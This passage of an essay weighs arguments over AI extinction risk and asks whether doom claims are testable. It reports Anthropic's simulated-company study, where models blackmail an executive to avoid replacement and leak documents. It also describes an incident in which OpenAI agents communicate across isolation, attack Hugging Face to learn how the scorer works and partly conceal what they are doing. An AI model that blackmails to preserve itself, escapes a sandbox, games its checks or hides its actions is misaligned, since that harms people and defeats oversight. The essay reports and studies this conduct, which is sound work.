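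After the extinction statement of 2023, Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He noted that new technologies tend to set off panics, and cited old fears that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. These examples leave out warnings that proved right, such as those public health experts gave about leaded petrol in the 1920s. Ng did not base his argument on these examples, however. He said he had a duty to keep an open mind, asked readers whom he should talk to, and promised to report back.

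That October, Ng reported that the people he spoke to worried about somebody using AI to make a bioweapon, or about AI wiping out humans by accident, as humans have wiped out other species without noticing. In The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he called these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and said they came down to "it could happen". He wrote that he could no more prove it wouldn't happen than prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find and destroy us.

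Ng is right that he doesn't have to prove a negative, and right to ask for details. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI who favours reducing the risk, made the same request in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*. A common reply is that a beginner playing a chess champion can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. The beginner can be sure because beginners have lost thousands of games to champions, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, but Axios reported that he told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

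Vagueness is a reason to distrust any estimate of the risk, including one close to zero. Ng gave the Senate his figure of one in 10 million two months after calling the scenarios too vague to assess. If he could not work out how realistic the arguments were, he had no basis for dismissing them so precisely.

Ng (2023), in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, describes giving OpenAI's GPT-4 a function that would supposedly start a global thermonuclear war. He told the model to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and said that humans were the biggest cause. He tried numerous versions of the prompt, but GPT-4 never called the function and chose other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change. Ng concluded that there was only a "vanishingly small" chance that a misaligned AI would accidentally wipe people out while pursuing an innocent but badly specified goal.

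The experiment does count against one old fear, that an AI would take an instruction with idiotic literalness because nobody had told it that people matter. GPT-4 had learned enough from human writing and from its later training to avoid that mistake. How much further the result goes depends partly on the number of attempts, which Ng doesn't give. As a rule of thumb, if something fails to happen in n independent trials, its probability per trial is probably below 3/n. A hundred failures would put the figure below about 3%, and getting it down to one in 10 million would take about 30 million failures. Even that would be a figure for GPT-4 and for prompts like Ng's. Dazed reported on a study in which GPT-4 launched nuclear strikes in a simulated war game, with the explanation "I just want to have peace in the world". (The version that produced this line had not had the safety training of the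 public one.)

A bigger problem is that the misalignment argument concerns systems that plan better than people do, and GPT-4 did not. Hinton and Ng would both have predicted that it would not call the function, so the result is little evidence for either view. A model that did call it would have been much more informative.

Ng takes deliberate misuse more seriously. For bioweapons he relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when one part of it gets faster. If AI makes a tenth of the work instantaneous, the other nine-tenths remains, so the whole job goes only about 1.1 times as fast. The law is sound, but it only describes how long a job takes. A terrorist who cannot do one essential step will never finish, and help with that step alone could allow them to succeed. Ng partly allows for this by saying there would be a case for removing data from training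 if AI turned out to reveal knowledge that is otherwise hard to get. Evidence could meet that condition. Seventeen months later, Anthropic could no longer rule out that one of its models gave significant help with such weapons.

Ng's later statements add more about motives than about evidence. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, from Halloween 2024, lists the money and attention that fear can bring, though Ng warns that motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance matter most. Hinton had already offered himself as a counterexample, writing in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023) that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. In his Halloween letter of 2026, Ng wrote that AI's potency gives its developers "real problems to solve", but he repeated his complaint about fear-mongering.

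It is still fair to call the claim that AI will escape human control speculative. According to Axios's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems cannot do so. They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Researchers can measure each of those abilities, so the claim can become more or less speculative before anyone builds a superintelligence.

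### Whether to wait

Bengio wrote in the 2019 thread that it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues", and LeCun's own estimates support this view. LeCun says airliners took decades to become safe. He has also said that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. If AI safety takes as long as airline safety did, the work should have started long ago.

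The best argument for waiting is that warnings will come first. *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects "somewhat less intelligent and belligerent machines" well before any truly dangerous ones, and merely annoying machines before those. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed the extinction statement and later regretted it, agreed that new risks would be visible long before they arrived. The incidents of 2026 fit this prediction rather well. But a warning helps only if later machines fail in the same way as earlier ones, and a system that can tell when people are testing it might behave well until it no longer has to.

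Early precautions can also be designed for the wrong kind of machine. Russell's robot had a fixed, written objective, but four years later the leading systems were language models that had picked up much common sense from human writing. A 2019 law regulating written objectives would not have covered them. The worry itself was less outdated than the robot, because training that rewards a model for passing tests can also reward it for cheating, as OpenAI found. Bengio said in January 2026 that his new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). If that optimism is justified, at least some of the early work was worth doing.

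Lead time is most valuable for precautions that do not depend on a system's design, such as isolating systems under test and monitoring them. The European Union's AI Act takes this broad approach. Constantin notes that its list of risks includes loss of control and models that copy themselves, alongside the more ordinary engineering risks that Ng wants regulators to put first. But precautions only help if they are used. According to The Batch, OpenAI said that monitors which track a model's reasoning would have flagged the Hugging Face break-in more than a day in advance. OpenAI already had these monitors but had not used them on those tests.

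## Whether doom claims make predictions that can be tested

Some critics think the most confident doomers have never said what a warning sign would look like. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They have a commercial interest in the debate, having founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs with AI, but their essay is more careful than Andreessen's.

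They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a murderous superintelligence as proof, but they want a theory that also predicts something about the AI systems people already use. They call a theory that covers only future machines "functionally unfalsifiable". They say Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easily companies would get these models to behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with both all along.

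Yudkowsky and Soares predict human extinction because they think present training methods give an AI alien preferences. An online appendix to their book lists six kinds of bad behaviour as evidence, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are human behaviours, and they note that Hitler was a real person.

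The reply is open to the same objection it raises. Almost every misdeed has a human precedent, so a theory of "human drives" would also survive nearly any observation. Barnett and colleagues do discuss one kind of behaviour that looks alien, which appears when people give a model strange inputs designed to trip it up. They set it aside because they see no reason to expect a superintelligence to face such inputs. They may be right, but they are using an auxiliary assumption to protect the theory from counterevidence, which is what they object to in the book.

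Barnett and colleagues also argue that the evidence counts against the theory, since people rarely catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. But evidence can't count against the theory if it is untestable. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a weak system with alien goals has good reason to behave well. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The comparison is fair, because a theory that predicts good behaviour now and murder later gets no support from the good behaviour. It needs some other observation to distinguish it from the view that the system is simply nice.

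### Endpoints and paths

An older version of the complaint, familiar from internet forums, is that anyone whose model of the world justifies confidence in doom should be able to use it to predict something new before doom occurs. Yudkowsky replies that endpoints are easier to predict than the path to them.

An outcome is sometimes easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is one half multiplied by itself 60 times, which is less than one in a billion billion. Physicists know this because they have measured many atoms, though, and the same law also predicts the path. In a large sample, half the atoms will have decayed after one minute and three-quarters after two. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can likewise say where it will appear in the sky next month.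 Yudkowsky's reply excuses a theory from predicting every step along the way, but the theory must still predict some of them. Critics are right that if the reply were used to excuse it from predicting any, the theory couldn't be tested until the final outcome.

Leonardo da Vinci is a better example for Yudkowsky. He guessed from watching birds that people would one day fly, and he was right, though he had no idea how they would come to do it. But he could learn from birds only that flight was possible. The same reasoning supports the claim that a superintelligence could exist and be dangerous, which is much weaker than the claim that it will kill everyone.

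No number of years without disaster can refute an undated forecast of one, but the sceptics have a hidden advantage, because only survivors can compare the two sides' records. If 1,000 worlds each faced a 10% risk of extinction per decade, about 590 would still have people after 50 years, and the sceptics would have a perfect record in all of them. The same would be true in every surviving world if the risk were 50% per decade. Both sides therefore need to forecast events that fall short of extinction.

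### Blackmail in simulated companies

Resistance to shutdown is one such event. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers and described the results in *Agentic misalignment*. Each model played Alex, an AI that oversaw email at a fictional company and had instructions to serve American interests. Alex learned from the emails that the company was turning away from that goal, that an executive named Kyle planned to replace Alex that same day, and that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers never told any model to blackmail him.

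The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model. In a second version, they gave Alex no goal and stated that the replacement would have the same priorities, so that only the threat of replacement was left.

| Model | Blackmail when the replacement has opposing goals | Blackmail when the replacement has the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
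| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0 |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

Instrumental convergence implies that a system has little reason to resist shutdown if its successor will do the same job. In the second column of results, GPT-4.1 fits that prediction well and Claude Opus 4 does not. Some models wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the successor's priorities, which would make their resistance consistent with the prediction, but others raised no such doubt and wrote statements such as "Self-preservation is critical". Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes.

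Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, in four opposing pairs, and tested whether it would leak secret documents to a rival company that shared its goal. It leaked some of the time under all eight, as instrumental convergence would suggest. But the rate ranged from 84% when the goal was to protect individual autonomy to 2% when it was to put ethical principles first, so the goal a developer gives a model seems to matter a great deal.

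The setting was contrived, as Anthropic says. The researchers rewrote the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave, and they removed the honest options so that Alex had to choose between blackmail and failure. The emails about the affair were an obvious cue for blackmail. The models may have known it was a test and played along. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider this, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. This makes it less likely that the models were playing along, but doesn't rule it out, because what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

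### What a test result is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives the doom model (the four-step misalignment argument) a 10% chance of being right and a rival model the other 90%. Suppose also that AI systems have an 80% chance of misbehaving in tests if the doom model is right and a 40% chance if the rival is. The overall chance of misbehaviour is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.44. If the systems misbehave, the reader's 10% rises to 0.08 ÷ 0.44, about 18%. If they behave, it falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.56, about 4%.

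A 44% chance of rising to 18% and a 56% chance of falling to 4% average out at 10%, where the reader started. A test that could raise someone's confidence must also be able to lower it. Since Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail as evidence for their view, they have to accept that clean results would have counted against it.

If misbehaviour is equally likely under both models, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader's estimate stays at 10% whether or not misbehaviour occurs. Much of the argument over the blackmail study is about whether the probability of misbehaviour under the rival model should be 0.4 or closer to 0.8.

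Language models learn from human writing, which includes a lot of fiction in which a computer resists being shut down. A model might blackmail Kyle because the AI in such stories would. Anthropic now largely accepts this explanation. In a post on X quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, the company traced the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Andreessen took up the explanation in May 2026.

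Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes the experiments behind that statement. Researchers wanted to know whether the blackmail came from a model's first stage of training, when it learns to predict text, or from the later stage, when the company shapes its behaviour. They put a smaller model through a reduced version of the later stage. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off, so they concluded that the blackmail came largely from the first stage and that the later stage had failed to correct it. They then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic sets for Claude and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although none of this text resembled the test.

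That is good evidence that stories can change how a model behaves. It is weaker evidence that frightening stories caused the blackmail, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. A cleaner experiment would train two models from scratch on the same text, except that one version would leave out stories about menacing robots.

If the explanation is right, the blackmail study provides little evidence about whether the doom model is true, because both models would have predicted the result. The explanation isn't very reassuring, though, because an AI that is imitating a film can still blackmail someone.

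Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on this test. By the arithmetic above, that should lower a believer's confidence, but not by much, because a developer can train a model to pass a particular test, and a pass would then be likely on either view. Anthropic found that training on similar scenarios had brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's score close to zero, but that the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. Results from tests the developer has never seen would be stronger evidence.

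### The July 2026 break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face did not depend on a scenario with an invented executive. OpenAI had assigned tens of thousands of agents to ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research afterwards spent six days at OpenAI. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

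About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given exercises that were accidentally impossible, and according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI thinks this drove them to cheat. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to check their methods too. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to get the answer keys. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built a check on the agents' methods.

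"Motive" here means the reasons that agents wrote down in their working notes. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". The broad findings rest on many messages, but the details could be wrong.

The incident bears on the claim that systems will adopt harmful sub-goals that nobody gave them, because these agents did so outside any scenario that researchers had written to tempt them. It also bears on concealment, since in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had disguised some of what it was doing, though only on a small scale. LeCun's point about leaky sandboxes explains how the agents got out, but not why agents tried to fool the scorer.

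The evidence on self-preservation, however, counts against the doom claims. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote about the incident in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Cotra describes agents that risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something, and reports that several that volunteered for such experiments ended their runs early. An AI determined to keep running would not do that. The behavior is consistent with the misalignment argument, which is only that a system stays on when doing so serves its goal, but it would be a stretch to say that the argument predicted it.

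The incident provides almost no evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill people or whether people could stop it. The agents were working toward a passing grade. One reader of Cotra's post suggested that "rogue agency" was the wrong description, and that the system was just trying very hard to finish its task, and communication and concealment were useful for that. That reading is sensible, but it does little to rebut the misalignment argument, because it is more or less step 3 of that argument.

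Both camps could claim to have predicted the HuggingFace hack. Zvi Mowshowitz called it "exactly what has been predicted" in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Barnett and colleagues had written eight months earlier that the most plausible risks were those with precedents in existing systems. One of their examples was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, and the break-in grew out of reward hacking. Cotra, who takes the danger of an AI takeover very seriously, lists five things about the incident that she had been wrong about beforehand, including its scale and the agents' aims. If someone with her views was that surprised, the prediction can't have been very specific.

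The break-in challenges one part of the Mechanize essay. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems are strong enough to resist control sometimes but too weak to take over, and they think developers will use that period to find and fix problems. It seems to have begun. Developers found a problem and responded to it, as the essay predicts, but the problem was much larger than the single-agent cheating of earlier models. The essay would be easier to test if it specified how many incidents, and of what size, would show that fixes were not keeping up with the problems.

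Cotra offers a forecast that people can check sooner. At the end of August she wrote that within six months, or by around the end of February 2027, leading agents would probably be capable of setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keeping it going. The word "capable" makes the forecast harder to test, since nobody may discover whether an agent could have done something it never tried. Companies could test this by asking agents to attempt such an operation under controlled conditions and publishing how far they got.

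### Forecasts with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes predictions that could prove false, the kind of risk that Popper admired in Einstein's theory. It tells a detailed story of AI's development with two endings, and in the darker one a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Kokotajlo and his colleagues said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, and they included many numbers.

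In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts in February and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, they had expected the best AI to score 85% by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. They had expected OpenAI's annualised revenue to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. These predictions were risky and the results are respectable. But the predictions concern how fast AI improves, and someone could get all of them right and still be wrong about what happens in mid-2030.

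The group has since changed its dates more than once. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) reported that Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the automation of programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecasts earlier again, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before. The group calculated from this estimate that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of such a speedup below 4%.

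They deserve credit for publishing that number, which plainly shows that their model failed. The model erred on the side of caution, and the error may be smaller than it looks because METR's estimate is imprecise (METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3). Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but a forecaster who revises every quarter will always have a recent forecast that looks good, so a fair grader would score the old ones too.

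The new forecast is that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is defined as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the humans than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so people will argue about whether the forecast has come true. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, but Lifland and colleagues are themselves calling for a slowdown. They ought to say now how much slowing would cancel the forecast, just as Andreessen ought to say how much regulation would cancel his. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. A forecast of 50%, the middle of that range, gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not such AI exists by then, so the result will be little evidence of their skill.

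The psychologist Steven Pinker is unimpressed. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), published on 23 November, he begins with the biological weapons and observes that 2027, the forecasters' most likely year, was about six weeks away. He acknowledges that their middle estimates were later. But 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and the extinction in their story comes in 2030, so the story will not be refuted if people are still alive on 1 January 2028.

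Pinker's case against the probabilities is stronger. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes Pinker calling such figures "moods with decimal points". The *AI 2027* group's dates for AI progress come from explicit models, which is why Lifland and colleagues could tell that theirs had failed. Neither side bases its extinction figures on a model with a comparable record.

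Pinker's own forecasts have not been very accurate. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, recalls that in 2022 Pinker guessed that larger language models would keep failing at elementary problems, such as adding one trophy to two. The next generation of models solved them. In 2023 he doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". Alexander is an opponent who chose his own examples, and they concern what AI can do, so they don't address Pinker's doubts about whether it would want power. But they suggest that he is a poor guide to how soon that question will become urgent.

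The most testable recent forecast of harm came from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Wennerberg (2026) quotes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*. In November, Shlegeris put the chance at "maybe 20%" that within a year misaligned AI will prevent people from going about life normally, whether through death, enslavement or side effects such as a major war. The forecast includes disasters that people would survive, so it could be checked in November 2027 even if it came true. A normal year would be only mild evidence against him, since he gives it about an 80% chance. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's prediction is less testable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months. Without a stated probability, a quiet year would not count against that prediction.

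In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed a test for the whole community of LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI. He suggested that members should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in June 2025. He expected them to say that the dates had slipped a little and that dangerous AI was still just around the corner. He admitted that he couldn't define "basically like it does today" and asked readers to help. Without a definition, almost anyone could say the condition no longer applies, because AI has already changed so much since then. A workable test would have to be based on harms that should have appeared by 2028, and not on what AI can do.
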